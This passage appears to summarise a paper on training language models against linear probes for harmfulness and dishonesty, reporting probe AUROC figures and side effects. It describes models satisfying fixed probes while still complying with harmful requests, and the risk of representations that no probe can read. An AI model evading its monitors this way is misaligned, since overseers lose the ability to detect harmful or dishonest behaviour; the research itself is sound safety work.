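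*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested the riskier approach, in which the gradient passes through the probe and specifies exactly how the model's activations should change. When the probes stayed fixed, the model soon satisfied them completely but continued to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment, training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Updating the probes required no new judgements, because the researchers ran the same labelled examples through the changed model.

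New linear probes could still read both concepts after training. Their AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. For dishonesty it was almost unchanged, at 0.98 to 0.99. Longer training might have a different result, because each update blocks one way of evading the probe, which could eventually favour representations that no linear probe can read. The paper leaves open whether the method would still work under stronger optimisation.

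Even a probe that still works after training gives the model little guidance on what to do instead of the behaviour it penalises. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, particularly from Mistral, were garbled text. Any of these responses can satisfy the probe, so an overseer who wants clear refusals still has to supply examples or rewards that distinguish them from the alternatives.
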